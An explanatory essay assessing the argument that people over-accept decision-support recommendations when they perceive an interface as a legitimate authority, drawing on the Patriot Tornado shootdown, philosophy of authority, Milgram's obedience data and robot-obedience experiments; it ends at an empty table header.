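# How the perceived authority of an interface changes whether people accept machine recommendations

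## The claim and the terms it uses

A decision support system is software that informs or advises a person who then makes the final decision. Physicians use such systems to help diagnose patients, and air-defence crews use them to help decide what to shoot at. Since at least the early 1980s, engineers and psychologists have asked why users follow the software when it is wrong. One possible answer is that people see the computer as an authority, entitled to give recommendations in roughly the way a doctor is.

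The US Army's Patriot missile battery uses software of this sort to track objects in the air, sort them by type and show each one to the crew as a symbol on a radar display. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, appeared on a course straight towards them. An electronic query for a friendly-aircraft signal brought no reply. The crew fired, and hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft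 as its flight path changed.

Trust was one of many factors. The RAF's board of inquiry also criticised the missile classification criteria, which were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when only Iraq's mattered. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed without its crew knowing. The battery's crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they followed their rules of engagement when they fired. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, nonetheless treated an organisational culture of "trusting the system without question" as central, and thought the operators had done more or less what that culture taught them.

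In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Mary Cummings, then an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, argued that computer interfaces can weaken users' sense that they are the ones acting and are accountable for the result. She cited the Patriot shootdowns among several cases. She argued that this problem grows when users perceive the interface as a legitimate authority, meaning a source with the right to be obeyed or believed. If the system can hurt people, the interface may become what she called a moral buffer, a psychological distance between people and the harm they cause. She hedged nearly all of these claims with "could" and "possibly".

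### Acceptance, deference and automation bias

Acceptance means adopting or acting on a recommendation, for whatever reason. Deference, a narrower term, means accepting a recommendation because of its source, in place of one's own assessment. A Patriot operator who compares the symbol on the display with everything else he knows, agrees with it and fires has accepted the computer's classification without deferring to it. An operator who sets aside his own reading and fires because the computer has classified the object is deferring. Another may fire because the rules oblige him to, in which case any deference is to the Army. Someone who knows only that the crew fired cannot tell these cases apart, so a high rate of compliance with a machine is not by itself evidence that anyone regards it as an authority.

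Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without seeking or heeding contrary information. It can lead to commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated recommendation even though contrary evidence is available. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates this with a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist directed pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not report it. For example, a pilot on autopilot may fail to correct a slow drift in altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.

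The clause about contrary evidence narrows these definitions. For Jovchevski and colleagues, a pilot who follows a bad instruction with nothing to contradict it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. They count the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias, reasoning that operators had seen that some displays were incorrect. The Ministry of Defence's account of the Tornado shootdown gives less support to that reading, since it describes a crew with very little evidence to contradict the symbol on their radar. Hawley defines automation bias more loosely, as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, and the Tornado case fits that definition.

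Automation bias does not always involve deference, either. People may fail to check a computer because they think its judgment is better than theirs, or because checking takes effort. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, psychologists who ran several of the early experiments, favoured the second explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the three attributed the bias to limits on how people process information rather than to a belief in the relative authority of machines. Their 2000 study found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions. Earlier work by the same group had found a strong link, but in a task where all the relevant data was easy to reach. Beliefs about the machine seem to matter more when checking is easy. If so, an experiment can produce plenty of automation bias and still offer little support for a claim about authority.

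A recent incident shows how easily the terms are confused. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, relaying CNN's unnamed sources, reports that during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command had a chatbot examine intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air before a closer reading exposed the error. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says this appears to be a textbook example of automation bias, but concedes that nobody outside knows exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. "Textbook" is probably too strong, because the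 published accounts do not establish what contrary evidence the analyst had. The officials can hardly have been deferring to a chatbot, since they learned only during that late review that AI had helped to write the report, and if they deferred to anything, it was to the authority of intelligence reports as an institution.

### Levels of automation

How much a person can accept or refuse depends on how much the software does. Engineers describe this with a scale. The version in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard that Cummings cited, has ten steps, and it runs upwards roughly as follows:

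| What the system does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|
| Offers no help | Everything |
| Lists all the possible actions | Judging and choosing among them |
| Narrows the list to a few | Choosing from a shortlist |
| Suggests one action | Agreeing, or finding another |
| Carries out the action once the person approves | Saying yes or no |
| Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Objecting fast enough |
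| Acts first; the four top steps differ in whether it reports afterwards | Learning of it later, or never |

Cummings put the low end of the range a little differently, at software that only presents relevant data. This correction is useful because a display shapes a decision even when it includes no recommendation.

The Patriot is hard to place on this scale. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the crew had about a minute to decide before launching the missile, which sounds like approval. Cummings wrote that operators had ten seconds to veto a computer solution, which is one step higher on the scale. She was describing the Tornado shootdown together with that of a US Navy F/A-18, which may explain the difference. A Defense Science Board task force, quoted in MIT Technology Review, called the operating protocol "largely automatic". A system that acts unless vetoed is no longer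 decision support in the strict sense, because the machine decides and the person may object. Silence then counts as acceptance, but ten seconds of silence is poor evidence of whether an operator considered the machine authoritative.

For tasks with more uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises designers to let software do no more than suggest a preferred option. Cummings's argument, if sound, casts some doubt on that advice. The scale records the control a person formally has, but she worried that staff who come to see a program as a legitimate authority will adopt its suggestions by default. She feared hospitals might do this with APACHE, a program that estimates when treatment has become futile. The software would then in effect be at a higher level on the scale, even though its code had not changed.

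### The argument in premises

Cummings did not set her argument out in numbered steps. The following is a reconstruction, and it tidies her up a good deal:

1. People comply more with a source that they take to be a legitimate authority.
2. People can take a computer interface to be a legitimate authority.
3. When they do, they accept its recommendations more than its reliability warrants.
4. Accepting the recommendations shifts felt responsibility from the person to the machine.

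Therefore, designers of systems that can harm people must limit the perception of the interface as a legitimate authority.

The causal order in the claim, from perceived authority to excessive acceptance to loss of responsibility, is partly an interpretation. It is the most natural way to connect what she wrote, but neither her abstract nor her closing paragraph states it outright. In the abstract, perceived authority aggravates a loss of responsibility that computers already cause. In the closing paragraph, higher levels of automation come first, and they may lead users to see the computer as an authority, to feel less like moral agents and to shift accountability onto the machine. The claim's conclusion is also firmer than hers. She asked designers to be aware of the buffering effect and to take care over particular elements. Her one worked example, a cheerful cartoon dog that served as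 the help feature in a military planning tool, does not look much like an authority. She objected that it made planning for people's deaths feel like a game.

The argument needs separate evidence that people follow an interface too much, and not just more readily, when they see it as an authority. Whether they follow it too much depends on how good its advice is and how much they followed it before. Some users ignore or switch off automation that would have helped them, which the FAA standard calls disuse. A little more perceived authority might help these users.

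The conclusion is about what designers must do, so it also depends on two assumptions. The first is that designers ought to prevent unwarranted acceptance and the loss of felt responsibility, which is easy to grant for weapons and medical equipment. The second is that reducing perceived authority is a tolerable way to do this. That is less certain, because users who no longer see an interface as authoritative may also ignore it when it is right.

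### The support Cummings offered

Her paper reports no experiment. It assembles other people's findings, and these support the premises very unevenly.

The evidence is strongest for excessive acceptance. She cited a 1999 laboratory experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which nearly every participant followed wrong automated directives that they could have checked. The experiment establishes the behaviour but not its cause. For compliance with authority, she cited Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, but she used them to compare victims in sight with victims out of sight. That comparison concerns distance from the harm, not who gives the orders.

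There is less evidence for the premise that people treat interfaces as authorities. Cummings cited research on how readily people treat computers as if they were human, and noted that airline pilots ask "What is it doing?" about their flight software. The question suggests that pilots see the software as an agent with its own purposes. But people ask the same question about cats without treating them as authorities, so the argument still needs evidence that people see interfaces as authorities and not only as agents.

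Her main evidence on responsibility was a set of interviews by Friedman and Millett with 29 male computer science undergraduates, from which the researchers concluded that even experienced users hold computers at least partly responsible for computer error. What students say in an interview may not match what an operator feels after acting on bad advice. She also cited a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which participants who were required to justify their performance in simulated flights made fewer omission and commission errors. That experiment concerns how accountability affects acceptance, but her argument depends on how acceptance affects felt responsibility.

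Her cases have a similar weakness. A badly designed interface contributed to people's deaths in both, but neither involved a person accepting a computer's recommendation out of respect for its authority. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, partly because its controllers believed the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so they had to work it out by comparing readings from different times. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, let technicians correct a mistaken entry on the screen and then deliver a lethal dose with no warning beyond the message "Malfunction 54".

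Later writers have sometimes drawn on the better-supported part of the paper. For example, *Human oversight of AI systems may not be as effective*, an article on military AI in The Conversation, cites Cummings for automation bias. To test the claim about authority, researchers would have to give two groups the same task and the same advice, some of it wrong, and change only how authoritative the interface appeared. If the group with the more authoritative interface followed more of the wrong advice, perceived authority would be the likely reason. Cummings cited no such experiment.

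## What legitimate authority is

The first premise of Cummings's argument is that people comply more with a source they consider a legitimate authority. Anyone testing this premise needs to distinguish authority from other reasons people follow instructions, such as a threat or a good argument.

### Neither force nor argument

In a 1961 essay, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt defined authority in contrast to both coercion by force and persuasion by argument. She later wrote that a father can lose his authority by beating his child, which makes him a tyrant, or by arguing with him, which makes them equals. While the father still has authority, the child does a chore because his father asked.

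*Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a Leiden doctoral thesis on why people obey digital technology, adopts Arendt's contrast and looks for its origins in Rome. The Roman Senate could not issue binding commands, but it had *auctoritas*, a standing that usually led the popular assembly to do what the Senate urged. The historian Theodor Mommsen called this "more than advice and less than command", a description that fits Cummings's worry about decision support rather well.

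Arendt's definition of authority excludes both persuasion and coercion. A user who accepts a program's recommendation because its evidence convinced him has been persuaded, and one who pays because a barrier will stay shut until he does has been coerced. In practice the distinction is less clear, because authority is often backed by the possibility of argument or force. Weggemans gives the example of a patient who takes her pills because she assumes the doctor could explain them if asked. Similarly, a soldier knows what may happen if he refuses an order. Computer users may assume that the data contain a good reason for the output. They haven't heard that reason, but they rely on there being one, and would presumably stop accepting the output if they learned there was none.

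### Authority over action and authority over belief

An officer has practical authority, which is authority over what people do, while a physician has epistemic authority, which is authority over what people believe. Philosophers sometimes say that the officer is *in* authority and the physician is *an* authority. One person can be both, as a senior surgeon is to her trainees.

Disagreement affects an officer's authority differently from a doctor's. A soldier can think an order is stupid and still carry it out, and the officer's authority remains intact. But a patient who thinks a diagnosis is wrong has not accepted it, even if she takes the pills.

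By itself, a decision support system that classifies an aircraft or estimates a patient's chances can have only epistemic authority. An institution can add practical authority, for instance by requiring staff to follow the system or to justify every departure from it. Weggemans observes that some judges and customs officers must consult such systems, and that their managers could enforce compliance. Software can also enforce rules directly, as when a form will not save until the user fills in every box. The Patriot crew described earlier faced both kinds of authority at once, because the computer classified the object and the rules of engagement dictated the response.

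Having authority also differs from seeming to have it. In 2018, fraudsters posing by e-mail as the head office of the Pathé cinema chain asked managers to transfer money for a takeover in Dubai. According to Weggemans, the managers had doubts but sent more than 19.2 million euros. People can also fail to recognize legitimate authority, as when an operator switches off a reliable alarm.

Cummings's advice to designers to reduce a program's perceived authority makes little sense if the program deserves that authority. Applying her advice therefore requires an account of when authority is legitimate, even though her argument about behaviour depends only on the appearance of authority.

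### Raz's account of legitimacy

The most influential modern account comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, chiefly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate over a person if she will conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by trying to work out and follow those reasons herself. For example, a patient already has reason to take drugs that will help her and avoid drugs that will harm her, and her doctor is better at telling which are which. Legitimate authority therefore varies by person and by subject. A pharmacist may have it over most customers on drug interactions, but not over a better pharmacist, and she has no authority over anyone's choice of spouse. Raz allowed that on some matters deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

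The second part of Raz's account concerns what a directive does once someone accepts it. In his example, two people ask an arbitrator to settle their dispute, and she is supposed to base her decision on the reasons that apply to them. Her ruling then replaces those reasons as their guide to action. A party who still weighs the ruling against his own view of the case has missed the point of going to arbitration.

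Setting aside one's own judgment entirely can work better than giving it a smaller weight. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no medical question correctly nine times in ten and a patient does so seven times in ten. If the patient follows the doctor only when he agrees with her, he is in effect using his own answer every time, and he will be right seven times in ten. If he always follows her, he will be right nine times in ten. Overriding her occasionally improves on this only if he does it in cases where he is right more often than she is, and most patients cannot identify those cases.

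People can sometimes tell that a directive is mistaken without redoing the reasoning behind it. Raz used the example of a long sum to distinguish great mistakes from clear ones. The total may be out by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo the addition. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, even if only slightly. Raz declined to say whether a clearly mistaken directive still binds. He thought authority would be useful even if it didn't, since people could spot clear mistakes without going back over all the original reasons. Similarly, software operators often cannot repeat a calculation but can sometimes see that the result is absurd.

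In *Authority and Reasons* (2010), Stephen Darwall objected that Raz's test, which is based on how well people do by following someone's directions, does not establish authority. Someone may save more sensibly for retirement by doing whatever a financial expert tells him. That gives him good reason to follow her advice, but it gives her no right to demand that he follow it, and he does not wrong her by ignoring it. The objection is strongest against practical authority, which centers on a right to obedience. It is weaker against authority over belief, to which Linda Zagzebski later extended Raz's account, since nobody thinks that a patient owes it to her doctor to believe him. The distinction matters for machines because a program might pass Raz's test, but it is hard to see how disobeying a program could wrong it.

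### Digital authority and the cyclist in the tunnel

Weggemans sets legitimacy aside and asks to what extent people can perceive digital technologies as authorities. He defines digital authority as a technology's capacity to produce output that people accept because they feel trust and respect, or are willing to act as if they do. On this view, authority exists only in a relation where one party treats the other as in some way superior, and it ends when the audience stops listening.

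Authority also requires communication. A speed bump slows drivers about as effectively as a police officer does, but it communicates nothing that a driver could believe or obey, so Weggemans excludes it, along with hammers and coffee cups. He also excludes nudges, such as default settings, because people are often unaware that anything is influencing them.

Researchers had usually explained reliance on computers by trust, which Weggemans describes as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act well. He thinks this misses cases in which people follow a computer without trusting it, or even while believing it to be wrong. One of his examples is a group of tourists who cycled into a motorway tunnel in Amsterdam. One of them, who blamed Apple, told a television reporter that he had seen red signs and thought he was not allowed in, but had followed his navigation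 app because it showed a cycle lane through the tunnel.

The story shows a conflict between two sources with different kinds of authority. The signs stated the law about who may use the tunnel. The app was at most an authority on routes, but the cyclist let it settle whether he could use the tunnel. The story doesn't establish why. He may simply have trusted the app more than the signs because he supposed it had a better map than he did. He also gave his account just after a frightening ride, when blaming Apple must have been tempting.

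A tennis match illustrates compliance without belief better. In the 2007 Wimbledon men's final, Rafael Nadal challenged a call that his shot had gone out, and the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system showed the ball touching the line. Roger Federer disagreed and asked the umpire, Carlos Ramos, to turn the machine off. According to a newspaper report that Weggemans reproduces, Ramos refused and the ruling stood, but he seemed to suggest that he too had thought the ball was out. Ramos apparently did not believe the output but followed it because the replay settled the call under the challenge system. The organisers had given Hawk-Eye some of their own practical authority.

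Something similar probably holds whenever people follow a computer that they think is wrong. Nobody can accept a claim on authority while still believing it is false, so users who comply anyway must be acting for some other reason, such as a rule, fear of the consequences or a wish to avoid trouble. These cases show that trust cannot explain all compliance, but not that the computer itself has another kind of influence over belief.

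Weggemans's definition also blurs the line he wants to draw, since it includes trust among the grounds on which people accept authoritative output. Its last clause, about acting as if one trusted and respected the source, covers people who act this way without real trust or respect. He describes how Washington State's prisons released more than 3,200 inmates too early over thirteen years because software had miscalculated their sentences, and he takes this to show that people are willing to rely on what a computer communicates. But staff who never calculated a sentence by hand had no judgment of their own to set aside, and they may have given the software little thought. They accepted its output, perhaps negligently, but it isn't clear that they deferred to it.

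### Whether a machine can hold authority

Many philosophers would say that Weggemans has misidentified the authority. Richard De George, whom Weggemans cites as an opponent, argued in 1985 that when people speak of the authority of a law or a book, they mean the authority of the people, or the God, behind it. The law or book only embodies that authority. By the same reasoning, a driver who obeys a navigation app defers to the engineers and mapmakers who built it, and a hospital program carries the authority of the doctors who approved it.

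Weggemans replies that people respond to the words and sounds of digital devices as the devices' own communications, regardless of who programmed them. This may well describe how people react, but it does not answer De George, because people can perceive a machine as an authority even if only persons can have authority, just as the Pathé managers perceived a head office where there was none. Cummings's second premise is about perception, so it does not depend on whether machines can have authority.

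A narrower dispute is whether AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), argue that AI systems cannot be experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They allow that a person who has properly integrated a system into her thinking may form a joint agent with it, and that this agent can be an authority. Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), is more willing to call the systems themselves authorities. He does not think they are ruled out by the objection that authorities pass on their beliefs by testimony, while a program has no beliefs and no intention of sharing any.

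Part of this disagreement is about the word "authority". If a program reads scans more accurately than any available radiologist, a patient has reason to rely on it whether or not she calls it an authority. The requirement of understanding still matters, because a radiologist who understands the disease may notice that an unusual case falls outside what she knows, while a program with high average accuracy may answer as confidently as usual. Accuracy on past cases is therefore a weaker reason to defer to a program on unusual ones.

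These definitions are somewhat hard to apply to familiar devices. Someone who reads the thermometer outside the kitchen window and puts on a coat has accepted the reading without force or argument, and has not averaged it with their own guess. If Raz's account is extended to belief, the thermometer seems to be a legitimate authority on temperature. That sounds wrong, and the obvious fix is to say that a reading is evidence, while authority requires someone who makes a claim. Weggemans reserves authority for things that communicate explicitly, which would exclude an old glass thermometer. But he counts a bleep or a line of text on a screen as communication, and it would be strange if a digital display made a thermometer an authority.

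A traffic light fits De George's view almost perfectly. A red light is a command to stop, and a driver who obeys it at three in the morning with no other car in sight has let it replace her own judgment of whether it is safe to go, much as Raz describes. But the authority clearly belongs to the state. If the light is stuck on red for ten minutes, drivers eventually conclude that it no longer conveys anyone's instruction, and they edge across.

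The navigation app is the hard case, and the closest to decision support. It phrases its directions as commands, such as "turn left", but it holds no office and cannot punish anyone. Its commands are really advice about how to reach a destination the driver has chosen. In a strange city it passes Raz's test easily, because most drivers will arrive sooner by following it than by guessing. Its claim to authority lapses when it directs a driver into a tunnel marked with prohibition signs, because the mistake is clear and the question has changed from which route to take to whether the driver may enter. An interface that phrases epistemic advice as a practical command may lead people to miss this change.

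### What Milgram varied

Stanley Milgram's experiments, run at Yale in 1961 and 1962, are the usual evidence that people comply with legitimate authority. Each participant played a "teacher" in what he believed was a study of memory. An experimenter in a grey lab coat told him to give the "learner" a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. *Obedience to Authority* (Uzelac and Yang) lists the four set prompts that the experimenter used in order if the teacher hesitated, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

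In the standard version of Milgram's obedience experiment, most participants continued to the maximum shock. This result alone shows little about legitimacy, because they might have obeyed anybody. But some of Milgram's 23 conditions changed the source of the orders or the setting. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the results of each condition against his handwritten data sheets.

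| Condition | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Yale, learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Yale, learner also mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Yale, heart-trouble version with different actors | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Heart-trouble version in a dingy office in Bridgeport | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the participant to carry on | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
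| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves another "teacher", an actor, in charge of shock levels | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| The other "teacher" suggests shock levels without being put in charge | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Participant chooses the shock levels himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Textbooks often cite the Bridgeport office to show that Yale's prestige mattered. The fairest comparison is with the heart-trouble version at Yale, where 26 of 40 people obeyed, compared with 19 of 40 in Bridgeport. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. Changing the actors at Yale lowered obedience almost as much as leaving Yale did. The man giving orders in Bridgeport also still presented himself as a researcher, so the move took away some of the setting's prestige but not his role.

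Haslam and colleagues doubt that legitimacy explains why only 4 of 20 participants followed the ordinary man's orders to the end, although this result looks like better evidence of its effect. Nobody in that condition explicitly instructed participants to increase the shocks, and obedience was low wherever such instructions were missing. Across all the conditions they analysed, 12% of participants went to 450 volts without explicit direction, compared with 49% with it. When the experimenter put the ordinary man in charge, 11 of 20 obeyed him. In their statistical model, illegitimate authority was associated with slightly more obedience, though they warned that this result may be unreliable. Uzelac and Yang report that legitimacy had the strongest effect in the same analysis, which is nearly the opposite of what Haslam and colleagues found.

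But they questionably classified the ordinary man as illegitimate in both conditions, although in one of them the experimenter had given him the right to choose the shock levels. Most people with practical authority were given it by a superior. If the appointed man counts as legitimate, 55% obeyed an authorised peer and 20% an unauthorised one, as Cummings's premise predicts. However, the authorised man also gave clearer directions, so the effect of legitimacy cannot be separated from the effect of clarity.

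Obedience fell from 62.5% to 22.5% once the experimenter left the room, even though he had the same credentials and had given the same instruction to carry on. This drop is also awkward for the premise, because participants seem to have responded to his presence at least as much as to his right to direct the study. Later researchers put robots in the experimenter's role to test whether a machine can exert that kind of pressure.

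Milgram's set-up also mixes practical and epistemic authority. The experimenter gave orders and, as a scientist, presumably knew whether the shocks were safe. A participant who continued may have been obeying him, believing him or both. Decision-support systems normally rely on epistemic authority alone, and they usually make suggestions, whereas the experimenter insisted. If explicit direction was as important as Haslam and colleagues think, Milgram's obedience rates probably overstate how readily people would follow a recommendation on a screen.

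Milgram's data have also been questioned. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often departed from his script, and that Milgram thought participants would find some conditions hard to take seriously. In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Niemi, Machery and Doris answer that participants overwhelmingly reported believing in the shocks, with little difference between those who obeyed and those who refused. They also count 20 replications, some closer to the original than others. In a recent replication, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found that 36 of 40 people in the standard role went as far as 150 volts, the highest level used. Obedience in this kind of experiment is therefore well established, but legitimacy's contribution to it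 is not.

Cummings cited these experiments for the effect of distance from the victim, writing that 70% of participants refused to give the shocks when the learner was in sight, compared with 35% when he was remote. The 35% figure matches the condition in which the learner sat in another room and did not cry out. The 70% figure appears to come from the wrong condition, since it is the refusal rate when participants had to hold the learner's hand against the shock plate. When he was merely in the same room, 24 of 40 participants (60%) refused. Her point about distance still holds, because 60% is far more than 35%, but her comparison combines the effect of seeing the learner with the effect of touching him.

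### Obedience or shared purpose

Milgram (1963) recorded participants sweating, trembling, stuttering and having fits of nervous laughter, which suggests that many of them had kept their own judgment of what they were doing and were acting against it. These observations fit poorly with his view that people under authority come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who worked on the meta-analysis) and Stephen Reicher proposed a rival explanation, engaged followership, in which participants continued because they identified with the scientific project and believed they were contributing to something worthwhile. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of interviews held after the experiments, in which 11 of 46 participants said without prompting that they had continued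 because the study was important. That is a respectable number for an unprompted remark, but about three quarters of the participants did not make it.

Uzelac and Yang report that in a later study of an unpleasant task, the experimenter's appeals to the needs of the experiment kept people going, while prompts that sounded like orders did not. They also cite a finding that people complied less as the prompts became more forceful. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because the prompts came in a fixed order, so only people who had already resisted three times would have heard "You have no other choice".

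Birney and colleagues tested the theory with a milder task. In their first study, 198 postgraduate students chose an insulting adjective for each of up to 30 photographs of groups of people. The task became more unpleasant as it went on, because the photographs began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park. Participants could stop at any time. Some saw the banner of a cognitive neuroscience group, with a picture of a brain, and others saw the banner of a social science group. The researchers expected neuroscience to look more like real science, and it did. Participants who saw the neuroscience banner completed 22.8 photographs on average, compared with 18.1 for the others. A second study found the same pattern, but a third did not. The researchers suggested that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by late 2020, which is possible, though they offered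 this explanation after seeing the result.

Even the successful studies do not clearly support engaged followership over Cummings's premise. A neuroscience banner may make people care more about the research, but it may also make the researchers look more authoritative. In engaged followership, participants identify with the experimenter "as a legitimate scientific authority", so legitimacy still has a role, but it works by making people want to help.

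*The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026) tested the theory of engaged followership by having an experimenter order participants to give another person real, mildly painful shocks. Participants who identified strongly with the experimenter refused at a similar rate to those who identified weakly. In exploratory analyses, refusal was associated with how responsible people felt, with right-wing authoritarianism and with the moral weight they gave to authority and respect. General attitudes to authority may therefore matter more than any bond with the particular person giving orders. However, the result counts against only part of the theory, because the study sorted people by their identification with the experimenter, and Haslam and Reicher give at least as much weight to identification with the science.

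## Whether people obey machines as they obey people

Cummings's second premise is that people can see a computer interface as a legitimate authority. This is easiest to test for practical authority, because researchers can observe whether people obey the machine's orders or stop. They have tested it mostly by giving a robot the role of Milgram's experimenter, including set prompts for anyone who tries to quit.

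### Renaming files for a robot

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) describes a University of Manitoba experiment that tested obedience with a tedious task instead of electric shocks. Participants changed the extensions of image files by hand from .jpg to .png, in batches that grew from hundreds of files to thousands. They were prompted to continue if they objected, and the session ended after five objections or 80 minutes, whichever came first. In half of the sessions, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat was in charge. In the other half, it was a Nao, a knee-high humanoid robot with a high-pitched voice, which an operator controlled from the next room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of participants obeyed the human to the end and 46% obeyed the robot.

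Those figures seem inconsistent with IEEE Spectrum's conclusion that people would probably obey a robot "nearly as predictably" as a human. But 46% is still high for a small, friendly machine that could not punish anyone, especially since the researchers had told participants twice that they could quit at any time.

Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that 76% of participants considered the robot a legitimate authority, although they struggled to say exactly why. This is unusually direct support for the premise. It also shows that perception and behaviour are only loosely connected, because if both percentages describe the same group, at least 30% of its members thought the robot legitimate and quit anyway.

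The robot and human conditions differed in ways other than who gave the instructions. The researchers told the robot's participants that they were helping the engineering department test an advanced artificial intelligence, and warned them that it needed "thinking time". Its replies were also less varied than the actor's. Someone who believes the robot is being tested may argue with it just to see how it responds. He may also take its requests for yet more files as a malfunction, which the researchers noted people may do when a robot makes an unusual demand. Some of the gap between 46% and 86% may therefore reflect the cover story.

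The same laboratory followed up with experiments comparing a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, found that about half of participants continued a tedious task for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Neither the robot's body nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect. The researchers suggested that obedience may be more closely related to the robot's perceived authority. That would fit Cummings's premise, but a correlation between the two could also arise because people who had just obeyed a robot for a long time preferred to think it had some right to be obeyed.

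### A coach that kept people practising

Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how long people obeyed, which is more informative than whether they obeyed to the end. Participants looked for hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, and the experimenter told them to practise until they felt ready for a test. The experimenter then introduced a coach called Alex and left the room. Whenever a participant tried to move on to the test, the coach urged more practice, using up to four prompts. It began with "Please continue with practice". In the last prompt, it acknowledged that the participant's performance was sufficient but said it was "absolutely essential" to continue. The session ended at the fifth attempt, and there was no test.

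The first study used 60 civilians, ten in each of six groups. Their coach was a woman, a Nao robot, or a Roomba in a 3D-printed shell, and was either beside them or on live video. After first asking to stop, participants practised for another 21.5 minutes on average with the human coach and for just under 10 minutes with either robot. They looked at 86 more images for the human and about 30 more for each robot.

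A second study repeated the experiment with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, where following orders is part of the training. It added Baxter, a humanoid robot about six feet tall. The cadets continued for 27.6 minutes with the human coach, 8.8 with the Nao, 11.4 with the Roomba and 7.8 with Baxter. Their training in obedience does not seem to have carried over to robots. It may have made them more obedient to the human, but the researchers did not test the difference between the two studies, and the human coach was not the same woman as in the first. She was also a fourth-year cadet, while most of the academy's participant pool were in their first year, so she probably had a seniority that the robots lacked.

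Participants may have done some of the extra practice for reasons other than obedience. No group practised without a coach, so it is unclear how much longer people would have continued just to do well in the test. The coach's second prompt also told participants that their performance could be improved, which gave them a reason to continue besides being told to. In the first study, the researchers excluded seven people who had not finished within the hour. These may have been some of the most obedient participants. If so, the averages are too low, and the underestimate is probably largest for the human coach.

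The coach's physical presence had a small effect. Participants continued for 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with one on video, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Similarly, in a more conventional obedience experiment with 40 people in each of four conditions, Dolinski and colleagues found that participants obeyed more when the human experimenter was physically present.

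### Higher stakes

Renaming files and looking at radar images are dull but harmless tasks. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a humanoid robot in the role of the professor who tells participants to give another person electric shocks. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when robot tells them*, two people withdrew in the robot's group and two in the human's, all late in the sequence, between the seventh and ninth buttons.

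The experiment that replaced the professor with a robot is the best evidence that people obey machines just as they obey people, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Hardly anyone refused the human, so the robot had almost no room to do better, and only one or two more participants might have refused a moderately less effective robot. The experiment does establish that obedience did not collapse under the robot.

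*When robot becomes boss*, a later experiment also from SWPS University, reports obedience rates of 63% for a robot supervisor and 75% for a human one. A study would need about 230 people in each group to detect a gap of that size reliably, far more than laboratory experiments of this kind usually have. After the Manitoba study, Young and Cormier (2014) suggested in *Can robots be managers, too?* that robots might take over some of managers' simpler tasks. But participants in the Polish experiment also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, which is a reason for caution because staff can follow an order and still do the work badly.

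| Experiment | Human in charge | Robot in charge |
|---|---|---|
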